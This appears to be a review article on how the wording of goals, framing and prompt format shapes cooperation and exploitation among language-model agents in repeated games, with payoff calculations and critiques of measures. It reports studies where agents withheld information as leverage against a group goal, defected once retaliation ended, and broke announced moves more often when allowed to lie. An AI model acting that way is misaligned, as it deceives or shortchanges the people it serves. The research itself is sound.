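# How the wording of goals shapes cooperation, exploitation and trust among language-model agents

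## Games, payoffs and the language-model agents that play them

A language-model agent is a language model that receives instructions and observations in text and repeatedly chooses actions. Since about 2023, researchers have placed these agents in simple games to find out how much the wording of an agent's goal affects whether it cooperates, takes advantage of other agents or keeps its promises. Most of the games come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and economists and psychologists had already used them to study people for decades.

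These games matter in practice because language-model agents now bargain, set prices and share computer systems on behalf of different people. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, give the examples of a finance agent with access to someone's bank account, a procurement agent that negotiates supply contracts and a customer-service agent that grants refunds under a company's policy. If each agent presses only for its own side, all of them can end up with less than they could have had. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that training every agent to be generous would not solve this problem. An agent that holds a person's savings should not give them away, and a negotiator should not split the difference when a better deal is possible.

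### What the agent consists of

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds each prompt, sends it to the model, reads the answer, carries out the action, stores the result and starts again. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so in a typical game experiment the agent's memory is whatever text the harness pastes into the next prompt.

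Such an experiment involves five pieces of text: a system prompt, a description of the game, the history of play, the model's reasoning and its chosen action. The system prompt is the standing text that tells an agent its role, goal and limits, though experimenters differ in what they put there. In *SODE* (2026), the system prompt mentions only a game played for points and asks for choices that seem reasonable. The instruction to maximise the total score is in the user prompt, which carries the request itself. *The Memory Curse* (2026) puts the rules, the history and the goal all in the system prompt. The objective (what the agent should achieve) is separate from the payoffs (the points the game awards), wherever the objective appears.

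### One round as the agent sees it

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) includes a complete prompt. It describes a repeated two-player game against a fixed opponent, in which both players choose Cooperate or Defect at the same time. It then lists the points for each of the four combinations of choices, the 70% chance of at least one more round, and both players' choices in the last ten rounds. The agent is asked to think step by step about the opponent's likely move and about which action "best serves your long-run interest". The model writes out its reasoning, often at length, then names its action on a final line in a fixed format. The program running the game reads that line, adds the round to the history and builds the next prompt.

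The prompt leaves out the name of the game, the opponent's strategy and the fact that every game ran for thirty rounds. At the stated 70% chance of continuing after each round, the average game would last a little over three rounds and about one in 31,000 would reach the thirtieth. By round 20, an attentive reader of the prompt would have good reason to doubt the 70% figure.

The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) names the game, counts down the remaining rounds and suggests well-known strategies the opponent might be using. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) withholds the name to keep the model from recognising the scenario. It also calls the two actions blue and yellow, and limits the answer to a single letter, which leaves no room for written reasoning. Recognition is a sensible worry because the training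 data of language models includes a great deal about this game, but the usual payoff numbers may be enough to identify it.

The choice of opponent also matters. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses both common arrangements, in which one agent plays simple scripted opponents or two identically configured agents play each other. When the opponent is scripted, the experimenter can calculate the best reply and check whether the agent found it. When two copies of a model play each other (self-play), each reacts partly to the other, and a single early defection can affect the rest of the game.

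### The prisoner's dilemma

A game, formally, is a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that gives a number for every combination of actions. A strategy is a complete plan for choosing actions. In the notation of *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, player *i*'s best response to the others' actions $a_{-i}$ is

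$$b_i(a_{-i}) = \arg\max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a_{-i}),$$

the action with the highest payoff given what everyone else does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which every player is already making a best response, so that nobody gains by changing alone. Nothing in the definition requires the outcome to be good for anyone.

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The story of two prisoners, each invited to confess and incriminate the other, came later from Albert Tucker. Most of the experiments with language models use these payoffs, with the agent's points first:

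| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the other player defects, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection gives the higher payoff in both cases, so it *dominates* cooperation, and the agent does not need to guess what the other will do. The same reasoning holds for the other player, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round.

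Games of this kind are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. With these payoffs, when the game repeats, two players who cooperate steadily each get 3 points a round, more than the average of 2.5 they would get by taking turns exploiting each other.

### What repetition changes

When the same players meet repeatedly, a strategy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history of play, and defecting in one round can lower a player's payoff in later rounds. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with the current one. If points in every round count equally, δ is the probability that there will be a next round.

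Take the harshest possible threat, a strategy called grim: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever. An agent that faces grim and always cooperates expects

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

An agent that defects now gets 5 once. After that grim never cooperates again, so the agent can do no better than defect as well and collect 1 per round:

$$5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

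Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to

$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

With a 70% chance of another round, steady cooperation is worth 10 points and defection about 7.3. With the 99% chance stated in *The Memory Curse*, they are worth 300 and 104. Two entirely self-interested players could therefore keep cooperating in the game either prompt describes.

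Tit-for-tat, a milder threat, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. It won both of political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. Axelrod credited its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and it is easy for other players to understand. Its reputation has since declined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025), tit-for-tat came only fourteenth of fifty in the closest mid-2000s replication of Axelrod's tournament.

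Because tit-for-tat forgives, it needs a more patient opponent than grim does to sustain cooperation. An agent can alternate between defecting and cooperating, scoring 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is worth at least as much only when δ is at least two thirds. At the 70% in the prompt described earlier, cooperating with tit-for-tat is worth 10 points and alternating is worth 9.8, so an agent that believes the stated odds loses only 0.2 points by alternating.

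Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much the players care about the future, because a player who cooperates with an opponent that always defects loses a point each round and gets no later benefit. Results known as folk theorems imply that sufficiently patient players can also sustain almost any frequency of mutual cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs alone therefore do not determine what two competent players will do in the repeated game, and instructions, training and each side's expectations of the other can also affect it. This makes behaviour harder to interpret, since a selfish agent may cooperate out of calculation and a well-meaning one may defect because it expects defection.

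When players know which round is last, the argument for defection returns. If the game ends after round 10, nothing done in that round can be rewarded or punished later, so both players defect. Both can foresee this in round 9, so they gain nothing by cooperating then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, rests on strong assumptions. People playing long games of fixed length tend to cooperate until the last few rounds, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, even a slight chance that the other player won't always defect can make early cooperation rational. Still, the prompt in *SODE* states the exact number of rounds, while the prompt in *The Memory Curse* states a 99% chance of another round. A difference in cooperation between two such experiments may come from that line of the prompt rather than from the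 objective.

The best response also depends on the opponent's strategy, which the agent has to infer from the history. Tirapongprasert and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play fifty games against each of five scripted opponents, and measured the probability of the best action before and after the model reasoned. Against a script that always cooperates, the best response is to defect every time, and reasoning raised its probability from 0.27 to 0.83. Against tit-for-tat, the best response is to cooperate, but reasoning lowered its probability from 0.71 to 0.35. As mutual defections filled the ten-round history, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. The model is small, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger ones. But after ten rounds of mutual defection, the two scripts have identical histories, so even a stronger model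 would have to risk cooperating to tell them apart.

Mistakes create a similar trap. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they go on taking turns to punish each other. In Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, the harness flips each chosen action with a probability of 10%, and the prompt includes a warning that players sometimes take unintended actions. A deliberate defection can start the same cycle. In one of the paper's games, two agents were told to maximise their payoffs and could not exchange messages. They cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. Their retaliations and returns to cooperation then fell out of step, and both defected in every round from round 20 to the end.

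### The other standard games

A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player receives some points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. Suppose four players have 10 points each and the experimenter doubles the pot. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20 points. If one player keeps all 10 while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 25 and the others end with 15 each.

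In a common resource game, the players draw on a stock, such as fish in a lake, that regrows from what they leave. Taking more increases a player's payoff now, but if everyone does it the stock collapses. The communication study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues combines this game with a public good. Four agents each choose to harvest apples or clean up pollution. Harvesters share the apples, and cleaners get nothing that round. Pollution grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two of the four must clean to hold it steady. An agent who stops cleaning in protest hurts the whole group, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma can withhold cooperation from only the partner who defected.

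In the trust game, the first of two players receives some money and may send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. A purely selfish second player returns nothing, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing, although both could have ended up with more money. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the share returned to measure trustworthiness.

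In price competition, two or more sellers set prices for the same or similar goods, and customers favour lower prices. If the goods are identical and the sellers have the same constant costs, each has a reason to undercut the others until price falls to cost. Repetition lets sellers sustain high prices by the same kind of threat that sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Economists call this kind of cooperation collusion, and it makes customers pay more.

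In hidden-role games, such as the party game Werewolf, each player gets a secret role. The members of a small group know one another and work against the majority, who don't know who belongs to the group. Players talk, accuse one another and vote on whom to remove. The minority can hardly win without misleading the others, so playing that role well involves lying.

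## What an objective tells an agent and what it leaves open

A prompt can give an agent the goal of maximizing its own points, both players' combined points, or its lead over the other player. With the same payoff table, each goal produces a different game.

### Three objectives in one prisoner's dilemma

In the single-round dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the four outcomes have these values under each objective:

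| Agent's move | Other's move | Own points | Joint total | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 | +5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that maximises its own points faces the familiar dilemma, in which defection dominates. If it maximises the joint total instead, cooperation dominates, because the total is 6 rather than 5 when the other player cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 when the other player defects. This removes the dilemma but leaves the agent open to exploitation. It will keep cooperating with a player who defects every time, scoring 0 while the other player scores 5, because mutual defection would give them only 1 point each.

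For an agent that maximises its lead, defection is better by exactly 5 whatever the other player does. Repetition doesn't change this. An own-points agent may cooperate in a long game to protect a stream of 3s. A lead-seeker has no such stream to lose, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0. Only rounds in which the players choose differently move the lead, so after any number of rounds

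$$\text{lead} = 5 \times (\text{agent's defections} - \text{other player's defections}).$$

An agent that always defects can never fall behind its opponent. Against tit-for-tat, it goes 5 points ahead in the first round, and no other strategy finishes further ahead. Cooperating helps an agent that seeks a lead only if the opponent answers one cooperative move with several of its own, which the agent can then exploit by defecting.

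An agent's behaviour does not always serve the objective in its prompt. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model play a game in which they need pieces of information from one another to complete tasks. Sharing doesn't change the sender's payoff, which comes only from its own tasks. Each agent's instructions are to maximise the revenue of the whole group. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a simple program that always asks, shares and submits, and OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many.

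The o3 agents could do the work, since they reached 95% when the software answered all requests for them. Neither the payoffs nor the instructions rewarded bargaining, but in 39% of their private notes the agents wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. In one note, an agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

The evidence of unwillingness is less clear for o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that withhold, because it reached only 17% when the software sent out all requests automatically. But without the automation, it reached 50% and answered 95% of the requests it received. Extra requests should not make an agent perform worse, whether or not it is willing, so the automation probably disrupted play in some other way.

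### How tightly the wording binds the agent

Instructions also differ in tightness, meaning how far they determine the agent's actions. In a ten-round dilemma, the agent can face 1,023 different sequences of the other player's earlier moves, counting the empty one before round 1. A strategy chooses one of two actions after each sequence, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible strategies, a number with 308 digits. "Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move" picks out exactly one of them, while "Be aggressive" rules out many without specifying which.

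The five steps below run from tight to loose, with invented examples of a friendly and a hostile instruction at each step.

| Step | Friendly | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed tactic | "Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move." | "Defect in every round." |
| Attitude instruction | "Be cooperative." | "Be aggressive." |
| Payoff objective with stated limits | "Maximise your points without deceiving or exploiting anyone." | "Maximise your lead, but keep your promises." |
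| Bare payoff objective | "Maximise the joint total." | "Maximise your lead over the other player." |
| Open mandate | "Run this shop for a year and leave its customers better off." | "Run this shop for a year and drive its rivals out of business." |

How tightly an instruction constrains an agent is separate from whether the instruction is friendly or hostile. "Defect in every round" and "cooperate in every round" both leave the agent no choice of move. The most common instruction in this research, to maximise one's own points, is neither friendly nor hostile.

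The order of the steps is only rough, because how tightly an objective constrains an agent depends on the game as well as the wording. In a single-round dilemma, "maximise the joint total" determines the move as fully as "cooperate" does. Small additions to a bare payoff objective also matter. *The Memory Curse* prompts the agent to seek the highest long-run payoff and adds that its current choice may influence the other player's later decisions. This addition rules out no moves, but it gives the agent the main argument for cooperating.

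Experiments have used most of these steps, usually one or two at a time. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asks models for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, which are attitude instructions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner compare a bare payoff objective with one that rules out deception and exploitation and one that invites deception. No published experiment seems to vary the wording across all five steps while keeping the game the same.

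The closest comparison is by Yadav and colleagues, who tested the group-revenue goal alone and then with a short protocol: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as you can. The protocol raised the number of completed tasks by 99% for GPT-5-mini, 83% for o3 and 78% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which had done well with the goal alone, improved by 2% and 6%.

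So tighter wording helped most where the looser wording had worked badly. But even with the protocol, o3 completed only about 31% as many tasks as the simple program. Paying agents a small bonus for each piece of information they shared raised that to about 49%. Changing the payoffs helped o3 more than changing the instructions did, while GPT-5-mini gained more from the change in instructions.

The comparison is a limited test of tightness because the protocol is also the best strategy in the game, so it gives the agent information as well as binding it. Agents also lose nothing by sharing, so the game is not a social dilemma. A proper test would need tight instructions that harm the group as well as ones that help it.

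### Why a payoff objective does not pick a strategy

In a repeated game, a payoff objective leaves a great deal to something other than the text. The argument goes as follows:

1. A payoff objective names a quantity to maximise. It names no moves.
2. In a repeated game with no known last round, the strategy that maximises an agent's own points depends on the other player's strategy.
3. The objective says nothing about the other player's strategy.
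4. The objective therefore fits many strategies and does not choose among them.
5. The agent has to act anyway, so its training, the opponent's play and the rest of the prompt must make the choice.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that no strategy is best against every opponent, and the opening move is enough to prove it. If future payoffs matter enough, the best strategy against grim, which never forgives a defection, starts by cooperating, while the best strategy against a player who always defects starts by defecting. The agent has to make its first move before it has seen how its opponent plays, so no strategy can be best against both.

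In some games, a good enough reasoner would still find a single best strategy. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, defection is the better choice whatever the other player does, and models usually choose it when they see only the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 490 such games without a story, and on average they chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time. Defection is also the best strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, if both players use backward induction and expect each other to do so.

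With no known last round, a good reasoner can still put probabilities on the kinds of opponent it might meet and calculate the best reply. Suppose the opponent either plays grim, with probability *p*, or always defects, and there is a 70% chance of another round each time. Opening with cooperation and then replying as well as possible is worth 10 points against grim and 2.33 against the defector. Defecting throughout is worth 7.33 and 3.33. Cooperation is the better opening when

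$$10p + 2.33(1-p) \ge 7.33p + 3.33(1-p),$$

which means when *p* is at least about 27%. If the chance of another round is 99%, half a percent is enough.

The objection is therefore right that an objective and beliefs together can fix a strategy, but the beliefs don't come from the objective. Two flawless reasoners with the same instruction should open differently at the 70% odds if one puts the chance of meeting grim at 20% and the other puts it at 40%.

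An agent playing against its own copy has another possible reason to cooperate. If the other agent will probably make the same choice, the likely outcomes are 3 points each for cooperating or 1 each for defecting, so cooperation looks better. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tells each agent how closely the other agent's answers on a benchmark matched its own, while reminding it that both are independently maximising their own points, and reports that such signals can induce cooperation. Decision theorists disagree about whether expecting the same choice is a good reason to cooperate, so better reasoning alone may not settle what the agent should do.

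Selection over time may not settle which kind of agent prevails either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner modelled long-run competition between their three kinds of agent. In the repeated dilemma, this competition had two stable end points, one with agents that avoid deception and one with agents that use it. But in a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers always took over.

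### What fills the gap

Training has a large influence on whether agents cooperate. In one baseline condition of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical agents decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute, without a manager or any messages. Claude agents cooperated every time and contributed 10 tokens on average, while Qwen agents contributed nothing. Cobben and colleagues found an equally wide gap between models when they presented prisoner's dilemmas as stories about arms races and similar dangers. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action that was best for both sides combined in 98% of cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. More capable models did not reliably choose it more often. If better reasoning led to a single answer in these stories, those models might have been expected to agree more.

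The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent's goal was to maximise its total points. Each also received a persona, a short description of its character with instructions to maximise long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play and stay competitive. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was a paragraph of prose, but only 23.0% of the time when it was a bulleted list. With 30 games in each condition, the difference is far too large to be chance.

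The size of this effect varies by model. The largest difference between any two of the study's three layouts was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2.

The two versions differ slightly in meaning, though Ye and colleagues treat the change as one of format. In the prose, the agent is told to adjust its strategy "to gain advantage while staying competitive". In the list, "Stay strategic and competitive" is a separate line, which gives competing the same standing as earning points. Some of the drop may come from agents that took the list as a request to beat the other player, since an agent trying to finish ahead has good reason to defect. Even so, the wording changed so little that no one writing such a prompt would expect a drop of 75 points.

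The opponent's play can amplify this difference. The same switch from prose to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points in self-play, where one agent's defections can provoke the other's, but by only 27 points on average against four scripted opponents. Claude and Gemini also reacted more strongly to the switch in self-play, but DeepSeek reacted less.

Underdetermination can't explain everything in these games, though. The prompt stated that there would be ten rounds, and in the tenth, an agent maximizing its own points should defect whatever it expects the other player to do. Yet GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its choices over the ten rounds, so even if all its defections came in the last round, it cooperated in at least 82% of its choices there.

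Some researchers make use of what a payoff objective leaves open. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes every agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted. It keeps this objective fixed and varies what agents hear about one another and how long the game lasts, so any change in cooperation must come from one of those two. The design is sensible, though the word "far-sighted" already favours strategies that give up points now for more later.

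### Objectives, framing and other parts of the prompt

Other parts of a prompt can be mistaken for an objective. Framing describes the situation, and can present the same choice as a trade dispute or as a favour between friends. A persona describes the agent. A permission defines which means are acceptable, and a threatened consequence is something that will happen to the agent if it fails, such as the operator replacing it. An experimenter can change any of these without changing the goal.

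Permission to lie should be distinguished from the objective because it can make agents deceive more. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents played a game in which they announced their next move before choosing it. They went against 44% of their announcements without permission to lie and 65% with it. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), explicit permission made agents deceive more but not win more often. An experimenter who added "you may lie" to a new objective could easily attribute the extra lies to the objective.

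*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), an early and widely cited study, shows how hard it is to keep these parts separate. It tested whether a game's structure or the story around it influences a model more. The study used four single-round games: the prisoner's dilemma, prisoner's delight, stag hunt and snowdrift. In prisoner's delight, a player always does better by cooperating. In stag hunt the best reply is to match the other player's move, and in snowdrift it is to do the opposite. Each game appeared in five settings: a meeting of chief executives, a negotiation over environmental rules, a talk between teammates, a diplomatic summit and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 each played all twenty combinations of game and setting 300 times.

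GPT-3.5 mostly defected, and the setting affected its choices more than the game did. For GPT-4, the game mattered more. It generally cooperated in stag hunt and prisoner's delight and defected in the other two games, but it always cooperated in the setting with friends. LLaMa-2 responded to both the game and the setting, and it distinguished the four games better than GPT-4 did.

The exception for friends is the most striking result, but it isn't purely an effect of framing, because the stated goal changed too. In the business setting, the goal was to make the largest profit for the agent's own firm. In the friends setting, it was to do what was "most beneficial for your friendship" and fit the agent's values. The game rules in every setting then included an instruction to get the highest possible score, so the agent playing with a friend had two goals that could conflict.

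In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, a short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Heydari and Lore (2024) describe the settings as telling the model to maximise its own benefits. This fairly describes the business prompt, but not the friends prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain one of its choices in the friends setting, it wrote that "our ultimate goal is to benefit the friendship".

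It is unclear what GPT-4 was trying to achieve. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 5 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 2. The joint total is therefore 10 if both cooperate and 12 if only one does, so an agent maximising that total would defect against a friend it expected to cooperate. GPT-4 seems to have interpreted the friendship goal as a request for harmony or equal treatment, which fits its explanation better than maximising total points does.

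*Framing the Game* (2025) describes this and other early framing studies as limited in scope and method. Later work separates the goal from the story more cleanly and still finds framing effects. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engel and colleagues in which framing effects among machines were sometimes strong and resembled those in people.

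Ye and colleagues described the same dilemma in standard game-theory terms, in moral terms and in terms of risk, always with the goal of maximising total points. The largest difference between any two descriptions was 19 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 9 for DeepSeek and 3 for Claude Haiku. Gemini's difference of 9 points could have been due to chance. The risk version wrongly describes cooperation as the safer choice, since a cooperator can end up with 0 points while a defector always gets at least 1.

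Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to stories that had described the stakes only in words. In the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken (also called snowdrift), the models then chose the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often on average. Most of the drop came from a few models, including the GPT-5 family, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed. Explicit payoffs may lead some models to treat the situation as a game to win, even when they aren't instructed to.

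In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) returned to the friends setting and removed most of the earlier confusion. Each of their six settings gives the agent a score of its own to maximise, and the friends version includes a warning that the friend's pursuit of satisfaction "may come at your expense". Their main measure was how often four small models switched between their two actions from one round to the next, with and without messages. Messages cut switching from 64% to 19% on average, but increased it in a few cases, mostly in the friends or teammates settings. Because this measure counts steady cooperation and steady defection alike, it can't show whether a friendship story still makes agents more cooperative once the goal is their own score.

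## How cooperation, exploitation and trust are measured

Most studies of these games rely on three measures: how often the players cooperate, how much they earn in total and how much their final earnings differ.

### Outcomes

For players A and B in a game of *N* rounds,

$$\text{A's cooperation rate} = \frac{\text{rounds in which A cooperates}}{N}$$

$$\text{welfare share} = \frac{\text{A's points} + \text{B's points}}{\text{highest joint total the rules allow}}$$

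$$\text{payoff gap} = \text{A's points} - \text{B's points}$$

Here is an invented ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which A defects late:

| Rounds | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 24 | 24 |
| 9 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 30 | 25 |

A cooperates 80% of the time and B 90%, so the pair's average is 85%. The most they could have scored together is 60 points, so their welfare share is 55/60, or about 92%. The payoff gap is 5 points. A's 30 points are the same as it would have scored from ten rounds of mutual cooperation, so over the whole game A gained nothing by defecting and B lost 5 points. If A had waited until round 10 to defect, it would have finished with 32 points and B with 27.

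If A instead defects in rounds 8, 9 and 10 and B cooperates throughout, the pair's cooperation rate is still 85% and the welfare share rises to 95%, but A finishes with 36 points and B with 21. Welfare rises because a one-sided defection lowers the pair's total by only 1 point, while mutual defection lowers it by 4. In a study that reported only cooperation and welfare, this game would look at least as good as the first, although the gap between A's and B's scores has tripled.

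The welfare share also has a high floor. With these payoffs, two players who defect in every round still get 33%.

An average cooperation rate can obscure when a model defects. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about 56% of the time in the cooperation games. Its cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round 9, then fell to zero in round 10, when the other player could no longer retaliate.

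Another common measure is the distance between the players' behaviour and the nearest Nash equilibrium. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) calculate it from how often each player chose each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the distance runs from 0, when both always defect, to 2, when both always cooperate.

One player can exploit another even when their distance is zero. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose at random, with equal chances of heads and tails. Two players who alternate between heads and tails also show heads half the time, so their distance is zero, yet the same player can win every round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found games in which this happened.

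### Strategies

To find out how an agent responds to its partner, researchers calculate its cooperation rate separately for rounds after the partner cooperated and rounds after the partner defected. In the first version of the invented game, B cooperated after all eight of A's cooperative moves (100%) and defected after A's one defection (0% cooperation). A cooperated after seven of B's nine cooperative moves (78%). The game doesn't show how A responds to defection, because B defected only in the last round.

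B's moves fit tit-for-tat perfectly, but they also fit grim and win-stay-lose-shift, a rule that repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 points and changes one that earned 0 or 1. An eleventh round would separate win-stay-lose-shift from the other two, because only that rule cooperates after mutual defection. Grim and tit-for-tat would differ only after A cooperated again.

Affonso uses these two percentages to sort models into types. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, Gemini 3 Flash 83.6% and 0.3%, and GPT-5 Nano 2.1% and 1.0%. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders that resemble grim, because they almost never cooperate right after a defection. But tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either. Grim differs in that it keeps defecting after the other player has returned to cooperation, and the two percentages count those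 rounds together with ordinary ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, but it may have cooperated to the end with nearly every opponent that was still cooperating. Its opponents were scripts, some of which defect often. If Claude's usual response rates also held in round 10, the final round, it would be expected to cooperate 57% of the time when about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9.

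Even the conditional rates can mislead when two copies of a model play each other. If agents ignore their partners and repeat their own last move, and some pairs always cooperate while the rest always defect, every agent will look like a perfect reciprocator, because it cooperates after its partner cooperates and defects after its partner defects.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, deal with this by taking both players' last moves into account. Let $p_{CD}$ be the probability that an agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, and define the other three combinations in the same way. Then

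$$\text{reciprocity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{CC} + p_{DC}) - (p_{CD} + p_{DD})\right]$$

$$\text{persistence} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{CC} + p_{CD}) - (p_{DC} + p_{DD})\right]$$

Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence. An agent that only repeats itself scores 0 on reciprocity and 1 on persistence, and grim scores one half on each. In 10,000 ten-round games among copies of five models, persistence was larger than reciprocity for every model, though only slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reciprocity was negative for Qwen3 235B. So these agents responded to their partners, but they mostly repeated their own earlier moves.

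### Classifiers that name a strategy

A more ambitious approach is to have software name the strategy behind a list of moves. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, did this with FAIRGAME, a program that writes the prompts for repeated games, runs them and logs every move. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They simulated players that follow one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift. In one version of the data, each move had a 5% chance of being a mistake.
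2. They coded each round as the result of the previous round followed by the player's new move.
3. They trained several classifiers to recognise the rule from this sequence. The best one on the data with mistakes, a neural network that reads the moves in order, was right about 94% of the time.
4. They applied it to games between language models and kept the games in which it gave a single strategy a probability above 0.9. They then added any other rule that also fitted the moves.

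"Win-stay-lose-shift" was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was "always cooperate" (31.7%). Mistral Large had the most even mix of labels, from 29.9% for "tit-for-tat" down to 19.7% for "always defect".

The last step makes these shares hard to interpret. A game in which both players cooperate for all ten rounds fits always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift equally well, so it adds to all three. If all of a model's games went this way, it would appear to use each rule a third of the time. GPT-4o's shares for the three rules lie between 26% and 34%, so part of its apparent variety may come from the counting method.

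The paper also contradicts itself. Its conclusion describes Llama as often defaulting to constant defection, but this does not match the 46.5% figure for win-stay-lose-shift. The main text links constant defection most strongly to Arabic prompts, while the appendix links it most strongly to English ones.

Han and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, are much more careful in their follow-up. They first check which of the four rules fit a game exactly, and use the neural network only to break ties or to label games that no rule fits. Of the games that the network labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6% fitted no rule exactly, and for win-stay-lose-shift the share was 97.1%. Han and colleagues therefore treat a label as a sign that the agent's play resembles a strategy, and do not claim to have identified the strategy it used.

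High accuracy on simulated players doesn't help much with this problem. The simulations contained only four kinds of player, so the network never learned to classify a player as none of these.

An older statistical method has a similar weakness. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They then estimated which standard strategies made the models' moves most likely. The best match for Llama 3 was grim, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then always defects. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, grim cooperates in only two of the hundred rounds on average, so the choice between labelling a model "grim" and "always defect" depends on a couple of opening moves.

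Fontana and colleagues also scored models on traits that can be measured without identifying their strategy, such as whether a model defects first, forgives, retaliates or defects unprovoked. No model showed all three traits that made tit-for-tat successful, which are forgiving, retaliating and not defecting first.

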